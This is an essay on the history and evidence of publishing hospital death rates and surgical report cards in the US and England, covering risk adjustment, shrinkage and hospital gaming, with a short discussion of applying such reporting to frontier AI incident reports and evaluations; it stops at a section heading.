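# Publishing government data for public scrutiny: the record in health care and what it suggests for AI incident reports and evaluation results

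## How publishing data is supposed to hold organisations to account

Public reporting means publishing figures on how well named organisations do their work, so that outsiders can judge them and respond. Governments apply it to banks, restaurants, factories and schools. They have applied it to hospitals and nursing homes since the 1980s, when the United States federal government first released death rates for individual hospitals. Ratings, prices and reports of harm followed. Legislators and researchers are now asking whether similar reporting would suit the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

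The idea of publishing data to hold organisations to account goes back at least to Victorian England, where Florence Nightingale analysed hospital death rates. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, observe that the issues in the debate she started are still disputed. Her contemporaries argued over the quality of the data, whether the rates allowed for how ill the patients were, and whether hospitals would avoid risky patients for fear of exposure. They also doubted that the public could understand the results.

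### Open data and accountability

Open government data is data that a government holds and publishes for anyone to read, download and reuse. It need not matter politically. Yu and Robinson (2012), in *The New Ambiguity of “Open Government”*, argue that people conflate two meanings of “open government”. The phrase can refer to politically important disclosures in any medium, or to any government-related data that is easy to obtain, such as a bus timetable. Their example is Hungary, where Budapest and Szeged published transit schedules that Google Maps could use while, in the words of a critic they quote, the country was “sliding into authoritarianism”.

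Yu and Robinson therefore use two separate scales. One runs from inert data, such as paper in a filing cabinet, to adaptable data, which strangers can download in bulk, search and combine with other sources. The other runs from improving services to strengthening public accountability. Adaptable data can help with accountability. In 2004 Joshua Tauberer, then a graduate student, launched GovTrack, a website that used his own code to extract bills and votes from a congressional site that offered no bulk download. At least thirty other projects came to rely on his copy. But a government can also offer adaptable data as a substitute for accountability. After a 2009 directive told US federal agencies to put at least three "high-value" datasets each online, agencies often posted material that was already on the web. A reply in the same journal, *The Uncertain Relationship Between Open Data and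 Accountability*, accepts the core of this analysis and adds two conditions. The information has to reach people (publicity), and those people need some means of acting on it (political agency).

In health care, the government mostly publishes data about other organisations. It collects figures on hospitals and nursing homes, many of them private, and makes them available to patients, insurers and the press. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) calls such arrangements transparency systems, meaning legal requirements that organisations regularly give the public comparable, factual information for a regulatory purpose. Journalists and consumer groups also uncover such information, but only a government can compel disclosure and impose the same measures and timetable on everyone.

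### Routes from publication to improvement

Fung and colleagues describe what should happen next as a cycle. An organisation releases information, users notice it and work out what it means for them, and some of them change what they do. The organisation then notices the change and responds. The cycle can stop at any step, or finish without achieving its goal. Congress required nutrition labels in 1990 to reduce heart disease and cancer, but a dieter might use the label to pick biscuits low in calories and high in saturated fat. The label would then change what the dieter eats without serving that purpose.

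Most people expect published data to work through choice. Patients compare providers and go to the better ones, and the others must improve or lose business. *Connections between quality measurement and improvement* (Berwick, James and Coye, 2003) calls this pathway selection. It requires figures that are comparable across providers, easy to grasp and available at the moment of decision, and readers who have real alternatives. Los Angeles County met these conditions for restaurants in 1997 by requiring each one to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in its window. Early research found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C. These conditions are much harder to meet for hospitals. Many stays are unplanned, location and insurance narrow the options, and Fung and colleagues cite surveys in which most patients ignored report cards and relied on their doctors,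 families and friends. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, nonetheless built its Hospital Compare website to help patients choose where to seek care with better information (Oddleifson, Xu and colleagues, 2021, *Association Between Hospital Performance Metrics and Market Share*).

Berwick and his co-authors also describe a pathway they call change, in which staff see their own results and improve the care they give. This requires data detailed enough to show where the problem lies, and an organisation with the skill to fix it. A confidential report would be enough, so the data need not be published. Scotland came close to testing this pathway when it published hospitals' clinical outcomes in reports that the compilers insisted were not a league table. According to Bevan and Hamblin, two evaluations found that hospital staff rarely used the reports. Berwick and his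 co-authors concluded in 2003 that neither selection nor change worked reliably.

The remaining route is through reputation. A hospital's managers may act on a poor rating because they dislike being seen to run a bad hospital, even if no patient leaves. The public has to do less for this to work, but the publication must be hard to ignore. Judith Hibbard, a health policy researcher at the University of Oregon, proposed four conditions, which Bevan and Hamblin adopt: the system must rank providers, reach a wide audience, be easy for the public to understand, and include later reports that show whether any provider has improved.

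In 2001 an employers' purchasing cooperative in Madison, Wisconsin, published a report on 24 hospitals in the region, inserted it in the local newspaper and sent it to employees' homes. Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler randomly assigned the state's other 98 general hospitals to receive either a private report on their own performance or no report. *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (2003) found that, about nine months later, the publicly reported hospitals were carrying out an average of 3.4 out of seven possible improvement activities in obstetrics, against 2.5 in the private-report group and 2.0 in the group with no report. Respondents at the publicly reported hospitals expected the report to affect their hospital's image but not its market share.

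Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005), in *Hospital Performance Reports*, examined 2,234 hospital discharges from the year before a public report and the year after, and found no shift towards the better-rated hospitals. Yet of the eight publicly reported hospitals that started with worse-than-expected obstetric scores, only one still had such a score after two years. In the group that received private reports, about two-thirds of the low scorers still scored worse than expected, and nearly as many did in the group with no report.

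The result supports reputation over choice as the explanation, though less clearly than later accounts suggest. The public report covered the hospitals in the cooperative's area, so hospitals were not randomly assigned to publicity. More than 85 percent of doctors there belonged to groups that practised at a single hospital, which may have made it hard for patients to switch hospitals. When the researchers adjusted for hospital size and for differences in the variability of scores, hospitals with public reports and those with private reports improved by about the same amount, and both improved more than hospitals with no report. In that analysis, the hospitals with public reports improved more than those with private reports only after the researchers excluded one large hospital whose rating had fallen.

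All four countries of the United Kingdom set their ambulance services a target of reaching 75 percent of potentially life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. England, the only country to include the target in published star ratings, was also the only one to meet it. Bevan and Hamblin attribute England's result to the threat to services' reputations, though they also examine evidence that some English services gamed the figures. But chief executives of English services with no stars also risked losing their jobs, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of public embarrassment from that of pressure by officials.

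Published data can also hold organisations to account when officials, journalists or campaigners act on it. Since 1975 a federal law has required American banks to disclose their mortgage lending, and the published data now includes the neighbourhood and the borrower's race and income. Few home buyers need to read this data for it to have an effect, because campaign groups have used it to build public cases against particular banks, and regulators weigh it when a bank asks permission for a merger. Fung and colleagues rate the system highly effective and cite research in which banks tended to improve their lending before merger applications. Data used in this way can be complicated, because specialists will analyse it, but it must be detailed enough to support an accusation, and some of its readers must have power over the organisation. These readers can also misinterpret the data. When American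 factories had to disclose how many pounds of toxic chemicals they released, journalists treated weight as a measure of danger and wrote headlines about the "worst polluters". Managers then had a reason to cut the total weight, whether or not the chemicals they cut were the ones most likely to hurt people.

The evidence from health care is mixed, and it is more favourable for what providers do than for what happens to patients. Prang, Maritz and colleagues (2021), in *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance*, reviewed 45 studies. They counted positive effects in 15 of 21 studies of improvement activity, 5 of 10 studies of how people select providers, and 10 of 19 studies of clinical outcomes. Only 6 of the 16 studies that measured deaths found a clear reduction. This tally gives small studies the same weight as large ones. Metcalfe, Rios Diaz and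 colleagues (2018), in the Cochrane review *Impact of public release of performance data*, judged the existing evidence inadequate to inform policy directly. The record outside health care is also uneven. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, studied eighteen disclosure policies and found that such policies are frequently ineffective or counterproductive.

### Comparing like with like

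All of these routes depend on figures that compare providers fairly, and a raw death rate does not. A hospital that takes the sickest patients will have a higher death rate than one that mostly performs routine operations, even if its care is just as good. Death rates therefore need risk adjustment, a statistical correction for how ill a provider's patients were before treatment.

Pouw, Peelen and colleagues (2013), in *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio*, set out the usual method. Analysts take patient records from many hospitals, ideally all those in a country, and fit a model that estimates each patient's chance of dying from facts such as age, diagnosis, other illnesses and whether the admission was urgent. They add up these chances for all the patients of one hospital. The sum is the hospital's expected deaths, the number who would probably have died if the same people had gone to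 a typical hospital. Then:

observed-to-expected ratio = deaths that occurred ÷ expected deaths

A ratio below 1 means fewer deaths than the model predicted, and a ratio above 1 means more. Some agencies multiply it by 100.

Suppose that two invented hospitals, Hillside and Riverside, each treat 1,000 patients, and that the model gives low-risk patients a 2 percent chance of dying and high-risk patients a 10 percent chance.

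| | Hillside | Riverside |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | 250 | 750 |
| High-risk patients | 750 | 250 |
| Expected deaths | 5 + 75 = 80 | 15 + 25 = 40 |
| Deaths that occurred | 60 | 50 |
| Raw death rate | 6% | 5% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.75 | 1.25 |

Hillside has the higher raw death rate, but it lost 20 fewer patients than the model predicted, while Riverside lost 10 more. A newspaper that ranked the two by raw rates would therefore put them in the wrong order. Analysts can convert each hospital's ratio into an adjusted rate by multiplying it by the death rate for all hospitals combined. If that overall rate is 4 percent, Hillside's adjusted rate is 3 percent and Riverside's is 5 percent.

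The ratio also has a weakness, because it judges each hospital on its own mix of patients. Pouw and colleagues imagine two hospitals where urgent patients have the same 3 percent chance of dying and non-urgent patients the same 4 percent. The model expects 6 percent and 2 percent, so both hospitals do better than expected with urgent patients and worse with the rest. The hospital with mostly urgent patients therefore looks far better, with a ratio (multiplied by 100) of 61 against 136, although any given patient would face the same risk in either. In real data from 61 Dutch hospitals the problem was small. When the researchers gave every hospital the average share of urgent patients, no ratio changed by more than 5.5 percent. Chance mattered more. In 2009, random variation could explain the ratios of 39 of the 61 hospitals, so many of the differences in a league table of all 61 would have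 meant little.

Risk adjustment also gives hospitals a way to game their figures, which means improving a published figure without improving what it is meant to measure. If Riverside's staff recorded 250 of its low-risk patients as high-risk, which is called upcoding, its expected deaths would rise from 40 to 60 and its ratio would fall from 1.25 to 0.83, although the same 50 patients had died. A hospital can also game its figures by patient selection, turning away people who seem likely to worsen them.

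Both are easier with self-reported data, meaning figures supplied by the organisation being judged. Outsiders then need audits or independent records to catch false entries. A count of harms also needs a denominator, such as the number of cases or the amount of use, to turn it into a rate. Ten deaths in 100 operations is a death rate ten times as high as ten deaths in 1,000.

### The AI case

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some laws define them by the computing power they use. Two kinds of information about their systems resemble the health data. An incident report describes an event in which a system caused harm or nearly did. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can find security flaws in software or whether it deceives its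 users. Developers run many of these tests themselves and choose which results to publish when they release a model.

California and New York have passed laws that require frontier AI developers to report certain serious incidents to the state, so officials and legislators must now decide how much of each report the public may see. People who want more disclosure point out that outsiders otherwise have little beyond the companies' own accounts. People who want less disclosure worry that a detailed report could show attackers how to repeat an incident, or that companies will write less candidly if they expect their reports to become public.

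## Published death rates for whole hospitals

In 1900 Ernest Codman, a Boston surgeon, began following up his patients and noting on cards how each had fared and which errors might explain a bad result. A decade later he was urging hospitals to compare and publish such results. He lost his colleagues' support and eventually his job, according to a history by OHE (2004), a British health economics institute. Americans first saw an official comparison of hospitals' death rates in March 1986.

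### The Medicare releases

The government had not planned the 1986 release. The Health Care Financing Administration (HCFA), which then ran Medicare, had used bills for patients treated in 1984 to list hospitals with unusually high or low death rates. The lists were for peer review organisations, the private groups that HCFA paid to check the quality of Medicare patients' care. *Quality Medical Data Is Better Than Ever, Hard to Obtain* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) reported that HCFA decided to disclose the lists only after the public learned that they existed. OHE adds that the press obtained them under the Freedom of Information Act. HCFA had not briefed the hospitals. It attached a warning that being on a list did not show that a hospital gave poor care, but the press apparently ignored it.

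Sidney Wolfe of the Public Citizen Health Research Group immediately used the lists to identify 33 hospitals with abnormally high death rates after coronary bypass surgery. Of these, 24 had each operated on fewer than 100 Medicare patients in the year, and at each one more than 14 percent of those patients had died, compared with the roughly 5 percent that HCFA predicted. Wolfe said that the hospitals should stop doing the operation. But a hospital with 50 such patients would reach 14 percent with seven deaths, when two or three were expected, and among hundreds of hospitals a few would have that many by chance.

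In December 1987 HCFA published a much fuller, seven-volume report on nearly 6,000 hospitals. It gave each hospital's number of Medicare patients in 1986, the percentage who died within 30 days of admission, and the range HCFA predicted for that percentage. This time hospitals saw their figures in advance, and about 45 percent of them sent comments, which HCFA printed. William Roper, the head of HCFA, wanted doctors and hospitals to be the main users. Carol McCarthy, president of the American Hospital Association, told the Los Angeles Times that such figures were of no use to the public (*U.S. Issues Data About Hospitals' Death Rates*).

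HCFA also omitted national and state death rates, which would have made comparison easier, and printed only the predicted range for each hospital, without the predicted rate itself. Its method of calculating the range kept the number of outliers small. Death rates were above the range at 146 hospitals (2.4 percent) and below it at 180 (3.0 percent). Under another accepted method, about 660 would have been above. Henry Krakauer, a HCFA medical officer who played a key part in preparing the report, attributed the omissions to "political sensitivities". He feared that readers would take any number he printed to be more precise than it was.

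### What billing records could not show

Medicare collected these records to pay hospitals. They included a patient's age, sex, diagnoses and earlier admissions, but little about how ill the patient was on arrival. A stroke patient who arrived unconscious and one who arrived with only a weak arm could have the same diagnosis on the bill.

The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the method in *An Assessment of HCFA's 1988 Hospital Mortality Analyses* (1988). HCFA had sorted patients into 17 broad groups by main diagnosis and estimated the risk of death within each group. Even after HCFA redrew the groups in 1988, death rates for individual diagnoses ranged from 4.6 to 100 percent within severe trauma, and from 9.9 to 79.2 percent within severe acute heart disease. The method would therefore underestimate expected deaths at a hospital that took the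 worst cases in a group. The problem was less serious for a hospital's overall death rate, which depended mostly on the larger and more uniform groups.

GAO suggested that HCFA adjust for the usual death rate of each diagnosis. HCFA's analysts objected that this was circular, because it used mortality to predict mortality. But HCFA was comparing hospitals, and as GAO replied, adjusting for a condition's overall death rate does not distort a comparison between the hospitals that treat it. The objection would be reasonable if HCFA were trying to explain why particular patients die.

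A small hospital near Dallas shows what the bills left out. HCFA predicted that at most 21 percent of the 324 Medicare patients at Mesquite Physicians Hospital would die, and 31 percent did. The hospital replied, according to D Magazine, that three of the 100 deaths had happened elsewhere and that one patient counted as dead was apparently alive. Correcting those errors would still leave 96 deaths against a predicted maximum of 68. The hospital had a better argument about its twelve patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Eight of them died. Their average age was 88, all eight had come from nursing homes, and five died within a day of arriving. HCFA's model allowed for age, but not for admission from a nursing home or for how close to death a patient was on arrival.

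The records also contained plain mistakes. Federal inspectors who checked hospital bills from late 1984 and early 1985 found coding errors in about a fifth of them, and many of the errors raised the hospital's payment. Errors that raise payment can also make a hospital's death rate look better, as upcoding does.

The evidence on whether hospitals with high death rates gave worse care was mixed. HCFA had published its 1987 results without first checking them against medical records. When New York's health department reviewed a sample of records, it found fewer quality problems at hospitals with death rates above their predicted range than at other hospitals. *Hospital inpatient mortality. Is it a predictor of quality?*, published in 1987, found that hospitals with high death rates treated sicker patients but might also provide poorer care. By 1991 HCFA could cite validation studies that linked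 higher-than-predicted death rates with poor care, but it still told the public in *Medicare Hospital Mortality Rates* (1991) that the rates were "not a direct measure of the quality of care".

Krakauer and his colleagues later compared HCFA's claims model, which was built on bills, with a model that added findings from medical records. Among 42,773 patients at 84 hospitals, the clinical model was better at predicting who would die. But whether a hospital looks unusual to the public can still depend on which measure of severity the analysts choose. *Judging hospitals by severity-adjusted mortality rates* (1996) applied ten such measures to the same 100 hospitals. For 32 of them, the death rate differed significantly from the expected rate under at least one measure but not under all ten.

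### How newspapers, hospitals and patients responded

Rudd and Glanz's *A Survey of Newspaper Coverage of HCFA Hospital Mortality Data* examined a convenience sample of 68 articles, covering 28 states, on the December 1987 release. Almost 95 percent of hospitals had death rates within their predicted range, yet 41 percent of the headlines were negative and only 16 percent were positive. The articles were more favorable to hospitals than the headlines. They named about five times as many hospitals with low death rates as with high ones, and they quoted hospital and medical representatives more than twice as often as government officials. In 69 percent of the articles, someone attributed a high death rate to flaws in HCFA's study. The articles gave readers no guidance on how to get valid data or use it to choose a hospital.

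Hospital leaders found little use for the figures either. Berwick and Wald (1990) surveyed a national sample of hospitals after the 1987 release and received 195 replies, a response rate of 78 percent. Of the respondents, 54 percent rated the data "poor", the lowest possible rating, for accuracy, 70 percent for usefulness to the hospital and 85 percent for usefulness to consumers. Only 31 percent had used it internally. Hospitals held similar views of the data whether their death rates were high, average or low. Those with high death rates were more likely than the rest to have used the data and to report that it had caused them problems.

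The next release, in December 1988, gave sceptics another argument. The Los Angeles Times, in *Report Points Out Hospital Death Rates*, compared California hospitals' results over two years in three disease categories. Most hospitals with unusually high or low death rates in 1986 were within their predicted ranges in 1987, and most of the 1987 outliers were new. Hospitals rarely change that much in a year. For stroke, pneumonia, heart attack and heart failure, most of the variation in hospitals' annual death rates was due to chance, because a typical hospital treated few patients with each condition. Overall death rates were somewhat steadier, and ten California hospitals exceeded their predicted range in both years. Roper told the peer review organisations to investigate every hospital with a high rate.

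Patients hardly reacted to the published death rates. In *Death and reputation*, Mennemeyer, Morrisey and Howard (1997) measured how the releases of 1986 to 1992 affected the number of patients whom hospitals discharged. A hospital with a death rate twice what HCFA expected lost fewer than one discharge a week in the first year, a statistically significant but very small effect. Press reports of a single unexpected death were associated with an average fall of 9 percent in a hospital's discharges within a year. For a hospital with 5,000 discharges a year, that is a loss of about 450, compared with about 50 at most from the official figures.

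If the risk adjustment is sound, a doubled death rate is far stronger evidence about a hospital than one death. The newspaper story included a name and an apparent mistake, and people could understand it without knowing what a predicted range was. The finding fits the view that publicity can hurt a hospital, but also suggests that the public responds to the wrong evidence.

HCFA kept refining the reports. The 1991 edition added nine surgical procedures and gave death rates at 90 and 180 days after admission as well as at 30. According to OHE, the agency stopped publishing the reports in 1993 after continuing criticism of the quality of the data. Mennemeyer and colleagues thought it was right to stop because consumers were not using the reports to choose hospitals. GAO's *Federal Efforts to Enhance Patient Quality of Care* (1996) records that HCFA still did not believe it had useful comparative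 information to give patients. By then some employers and states were providing such information themselves, including New York, which published death rates for heart surgery by hospital and by surgeon.

### Cleveland and deaths after discharge

In Cleveland, employers tried to create the demand that Medicare's reports had lacked. Businesses, hospitals and doctors set up Cleveland Health Quality Choice in 1989 because local health costs were high. The employers would steer their staff towards hospitals with good results, a principle called "Buy Right". The programme first published data in 1992.

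The programme counted deaths in hospital, and these fell, but much of the apparent improvement was a change in where patients died. Among 91,539 Medicare patients whom the area's hospitals admitted for six common conditions between 1991 and 1997, deaths soon after discharge rose. When researchers counted every death within 30 days of admission, in or out of hospital, they found a significant decline for only two of the six conditions, heart failure and chronic lung disease.

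Hospitals may have sent dying patients home for reasons other than improving their figures. Since the early 1980s, Medicare's payment rules had given hospitals throughout the country a reason to discharge patients early. The Cleveland analysis followed one area over time, so it cannot show what would have happened without the programme. It does show that the number of deaths in hospital can fall even when patients are no more likely to survive. HCFA had avoided this problem in 1987 by counting deaths within 30 days of admission, including those after discharge.

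The programme ended in 1999. One hospital withdrew, complaining that employers used the data mainly to negotiate with the hospitals they already dealt with, and that taking part was not worth the cost of collecting it. Co-operation among the other hospitals then broke down.

### The cautious return of 2007

In June 2007 Medicare's agency, by then called the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), resumed publishing data on hospital deaths, but only for heart attack and heart failure. The public could see whether a hospital's death rate was better than, worse than or the same as expected of an average hospital, but not the rate itself, unless the hospital chose to disclose it. David Schulke, who represented the organisations that help poor performers improve, told Sarah Klein of the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, that the government wanted a statistic "as close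 to unassailable as possible".

More than 98 percent of hospitals performed as expected. For heart attack, 17 hospitals nationwide did better than expected and seven did worse. For heart failure, 38 did better and 35 did worse. Denise Love, who led an association of public and private health data agencies, told Klein that even unsophisticated observers would assume there were more good hospitals than that, and probably more bad ones.

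Part of the explanation is a technique that statisticians call shrinkage. When a hospital has few patients, its own death rate is an unreliable guide, so the model mixes it with the average for all hospitals. In simplified form:

adjusted rate = w × the hospital's own rate + (1 − w) × the average rate

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the number of patients. Suppose the average death rate is 16 percent, and 30 percent of patients die at each of two hospitals with similar patients. The first hospital treated 20 patients and has a weight of one-sixth, so its adjusted rate is about 18 percent, close to average. The second treated 500 and has a weight of five-sixths, so its adjusted rate is about 28 percent.

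Harlan Krumholz of Yale University, who developed the method with colleagues from Yale and Harvard, defended it as essential. Without it, small hospitals would fill both ends of the table by chance, and he said one must be "very, very confident" before declaring a hospital an outlier. Edward Hannan, who helped create New York's model for heart surgery, replied, "You're disguising the result." He said small hospitals tend to get worse results in procedures where practice matters. If so, a model that pulls their results towards the average for all hospitals hides a problem that patients should know about.

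Krumholz's argument is stronger if the purpose is to accuse a hospital, since a false accusation does harm and a small hospital cannot easily disprove one. A patient choosing a hospital wants the best estimate of the risk rather than proof, which favours Hannan's argument. A model could partly meet Hannan's objection by pulling a small hospital's estimated death rate towards the average for other small hospitals, but it would then mark down a good small hospital for its size.

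Many hospitals accepted the shrinkage, which mostly favoured them, but disputed the risk adjustment. They objected that CMS still based it on bills and made no allowance for patients who had chosen comfort over treatment. Models based on bills had improved since the 1980s, however. *An Administrative Claims Model for Profiling Hospital 30-Day Mortality Rates* found that a later model of this kind, for pneumonia, gave state-level results that closely matched those from medical records. The model's developers lacked the records to repeat the test for individual hospitals, though an earlier model for heart attack had passed a similar hospital-level test.

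Medicare's Hospital Compare website used better models, but researchers found no link between public reporting on the site and any improvement in 30-day death rates for the reported conditions, according to Medical Xpress (2016).

### England's ratios and Mid Staffordshire

In England a private company, Dr Foster, began publishing death ratios for hospitals in 2001. Brian Jarman and colleagues at Imperial College London had developed the method, which used routine records to divide the number of deaths in hospital by the number expected, then multiplied the result by 100. In 2007 Dr Foster published a ratio of 127, or 27 percent more deaths than expected, for Mid Staffordshire, the trust that ran Stafford Hospital in the English Midlands.

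The trust's managers blamed poor coding and put much of their effort into correcting the records. Meanwhile, relatives of patients who had died there were campaigning for an inquiry, and the Healthcare Commission, then the regulator, received further statistical alerts about deaths from particular conditions. It opened an investigation in 2008 and reported a year later that the hospital had too few nurses and doctors, and that receptionists without medical training decided how urgently new arrivals in the emergency department needed attention. The ratio could not have revealed any of this by itself, but it helped direct investigators to the hospital, which is what HCFA had first intended its own lists to do.

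The death rate at Stafford Hospital was a poor guide to how many patients the hospital had failed. Newspapers reported that between 400 and 1,200 patients had died needlessly, a range based on comparing actual with expected deaths. Robert Francis, the barrister who led two later inquiries into the Mid Staffordshire trust, which ran the hospital, concluded that it would be unsafe to infer any particular number of avoidable deaths from such figures. Deaths can exceed the expected number because of bad care, but also because of chance, the way diagnoses were recorded, or illness not accounted for in the model.

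The managers' excuse was plausible because coding did affect the ratios. Dr Foster's model allowed for palliative care, which aims to relieve suffering rather than to cure. This was fair, because a hospital should not look dangerous for looking after people who have come there to die. But using the palliative-care code more often also lowered a hospital's ratio. After new guidance in 2007 widened the code's use, some hospitals, including Mid Staffordshire, applied it to many more of the patients who died, and their ratios fell. Some of the new codes corrected earlier omissions, but nobody could tell from the ratio alone whether a fall came from such corrections, upcoding or better care.

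In 2011 the National Health Service introduced an official death ratio that makes no allowance for palliative care and counts deaths within 30 days of discharge as well as deaths in hospital. A hospital cannot improve this figure by relabelling dying patients as palliative care cases or by sending them home. But the ratio is less fair to hospitals in places with few hospices, because those hospitals admit more people who are already dying.

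## New York's report cards on heart surgery

New York's health department collected clinical data from hospitals, whereas Medicare relied on bills. It began with one operation, coronary artery bypass surgery, in which the surgeon uses a blood vessel from another part of the body to carry blood around a blockage in the heart's arteries. Hospitals perform the operation often and a few patients in every hundred die, so there are enough cases and deaths to compare hospitals. New York was the first American state to require such reporting, and its system became a model for others, according to Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*.

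### The registry and the Newsday lawsuit

In 1988 New York's health commissioner saw figures showing that deaths and complications after heart surgery had differed widely between hospitals over several years. He could not tell whether some hospitals gave worse care or took sicker patients. In 1989 the state health department set up a registry, the Cardiac Surgery Reporting System, with guidance from a committee of practising heart surgeons, cardiologists and other specialists. The University at Albany's *Cardiac Quality Improvement Initiative* dates a second registry, for angioplasty, to 1991. In angioplasty, a cardiologist opens a blocked artery from inside with a balloon on a thin tube.

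For every bypass patient, the hospital reports who operated, whether the patient died in hospital, and which of about 40 conditions the patient had, such as diabetes, kidney failure or an earlier heart attack. *The Role of Information in Medical Markets* (Cutler, Huckman and Landrum, 2004) describes how the state uses these facts to predict each patient's chance of dying. The state then multiplies each ratio of actual to predicted deaths by its average death rate to get an adjusted death rate.

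The department first released hospitals' results in December 1990. According to Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, it gave them to the New York Times with the hospitals identified only by number, and the names followed a day later. Chassin, Hannan and DeBuono (1996), who wrote from the department's side, complain in *M.D.'S DESCRIBE CONCERNS ABOUT PUBLIC RELEASE OF OUTCOME STATISTICS* that the early press coverage ranked the hospitals and made differences of a few tenths of a percentage point look important.

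At first the department withheld surgeons' names. In May 1991 the Los Angeles Times, in *Are Patients Entitled to Know Doctor’s Record of Competence?*, described a "Dr. X" for whom 17 of every 100 bypass patients had died the year before, while some colleagues had fewer than five deaths per 100. The state would not identify him. Newsday, a Long Island newspaper, sued for the surgeons' results under New York's Freedom of Information Law. Officials resisted because most surgeons did too few operations in a year to give a stable death rate. They lost the case, and Newsday published the results in December 1991.

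The officials had a point. In that first list the median surgeon had an adjusted death rate of 3.51 percent, but individual rates ranged from zero to 62.26 percent, as Mukamel, Weimer and colleagues (2004) report in *Quality report cards, selection of cardiac surgeons, and racial disparities*. The extremes probably belonged to surgeons with very few patients. A surgeon with a true death rate of 3.5 percent will, by chance alone, lose at least four of 50 patients (8 percent) about one time in ten.

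Doctors were furious, and the advisory committee voted overwhelmingly to recommend that hospitals hide surgeons' identities in the data they submitted. The department wanted to keep the identities because earlier New York research had linked low numbers of operations to high death rates. In 1992 the two sides agreed on a compromise in which the state would combine three years of results and name only surgeons who had done at least 200 operations at one hospital in that time.

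This got rid of the absurd figures, but 200 operations is still a small sample. The surgeon with a true rate of 3.5 percent would usually lose between 2 and 12 of 200 patients, for a published rate of 1 to 6 percent. The rule also exempted the surgeons who operated least, even though the department's own research gave patients the most reason to ask about them.

Pennsylvania published bypass results for both hospitals and surgeons in November 1992.

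### The fall in deaths

*Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan et al., 1994) reported that the share of bypass patients who died in hospital fell from 3.52 percent in 1989 to 2.78 percent in 1992. The risk-adjusted rate fell much more, from 4.17 to 2.45 percent, a 41 percent drop.

Outside researchers using Medicare's records also found a large improvement. In *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling*, Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) found that among patients aged 65 or over, the unadjusted death rate within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33 percent in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19 percent nationally. By 1992 New York had the lowest risk-adjusted rate of any state.

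Peterson and his co-authors also checked whether patients were having more trouble getting surgery. The share of New York residents who went to other states for surgery fell from 12.5 to 11.3 percent, when it should have risen if New York surgeons had been turning people away. Elderly heart attack patients in New York also became more likely to have a bypass. The researchers cautioned that surgeons might have changed their practice after 1992, according to California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE*.

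One hospital shows how the data could save lives. Its staff found that they were not spending enough time stabilising emergency patients before surgery, and that they used a heart-support pump less often than other hospitals did. After they changed both practices, deaths among emergency bypass patients fell from 11 of 42 in 1992 to none of 54 in 1993, according to *Managed competition can it improve quality*. A change this large is very unlikely to be luck, and the hospital did not achieve it by doing fewer emergency operations. But the staff found these problems by comparing their practice with that of other hospitals, which they could have done from a confidential report.

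New York's deaths would also have fallen without any report cards. Bypass surgery was getting safer nationwide, and matching the national trend would have given the state more than half of the improvement that Peterson and colleagues measured. Ghali and others, cited by Cutler and colleagues, found that deaths fell about as fast in Massachusetts, which had no report cards, as in New York between 1990 and 1992. Heart surgeons in northern New England improved their results without public rankings by visiting one another's hospitals and comparing methods. Relias Media's *Make cardio stats work for, not against you* reports that Pennsylvania's agency credited publication with a 26 percent fall in bypass deaths over four years, but the state's trend alone cannot show how much of the fall was due to publication.

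Cutler and colleagues avoided the problem of national trends by comparing hospitals within New York from 1991 to 1999. In the year after the state first flagged a hospital for high mortality, its adjusted death rate was 1.2 percentage points lower than the researchers would otherwise have predicted. The flagged hospitals had averaged 3.82 percent before, so this was a big improvement. Some of it was probably due to chance, since a hospital is more likely to be flagged after an unusually bad period and would tend to do better afterwards anyway. Hospitals that the state had praised for low mortality got slightly worse, as one would expect if chance played a part.

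### Recording more illness

The 41 percent fall in the risk-adjusted death rate also depends on what hospitals recorded about their patients. The unadjusted death rate in Hannan's study fell by only 21 percent. The rest came from patients' predicted risk, which must have risen by about a third between 1989 and 1992 to produce the published figures. Either New York's surgeons were operating on much sicker people, or hospitals were recording more of their patients' illnesses.

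Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, found that between 1989 and 1991 the share of bypass patients recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from 6.9 to 17.4 percent, heart failure from 1.7 to 7.6 percent, and kidney failure from 0.4 to 2.8 percent. A population of patients does not change that fast, which suggests that hospitals were recording these conditions more often. Green and Wintfeld estimated that the extra recording accounted for 41 percent of the fall in the adjusted death rate.

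A hypothetical example shows why a hospital might want to record more of its patients' health conditions. Suppose a surgeon has operated on 200 patients and eight have died, a rate of 4 percent. The state average is 3 percent, and the model at first predicts a 3 percent risk of death for each of her patients. Recording lung disease would raise a patient's predicted risk to 4.5 percent, and recording heart failure would raise it to 9 percent.

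| What the hospital records | Expected deaths | Predicted rate | Adjusted death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra diagnoses | 6.0 | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Lung disease in 40 patients | 6.6 | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Lung disease in 40 and heart failure in 20 others | 7.8 | 3.9% | 3.1% |

Recording extra diagnoses for 60 patients lowers the surgeon's risk-adjusted death rate from a third above the state average to almost level with it, even though eight patients died either way.

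The diagnoses might all be true. In 1989 hospitals had little reason to list every illness, and they may have started filling in the form properly once the figures mattered to them. That would not be cheating, but the trend would still be misleading, because the 1989 records would have made patients look healthier than they were and their surgeons look worse than they were.

Chassin and colleagues reply that the department checked the hospitals' entries. Its auditors compared a sample of them with patients' medical records, and each time the risk they calculated from the records did not differ significantly from the risk based on the entries. This is good evidence against widespread made-up entries. But the department first audited the data in 1989 and did not begin annual audits until 1992, so audits were least frequent when recorded illness was rising fastest. An audit of this kind also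 cannot detect a doctor who describes a mild cough as a serious illness in the medical record itself.

### Turning patients away

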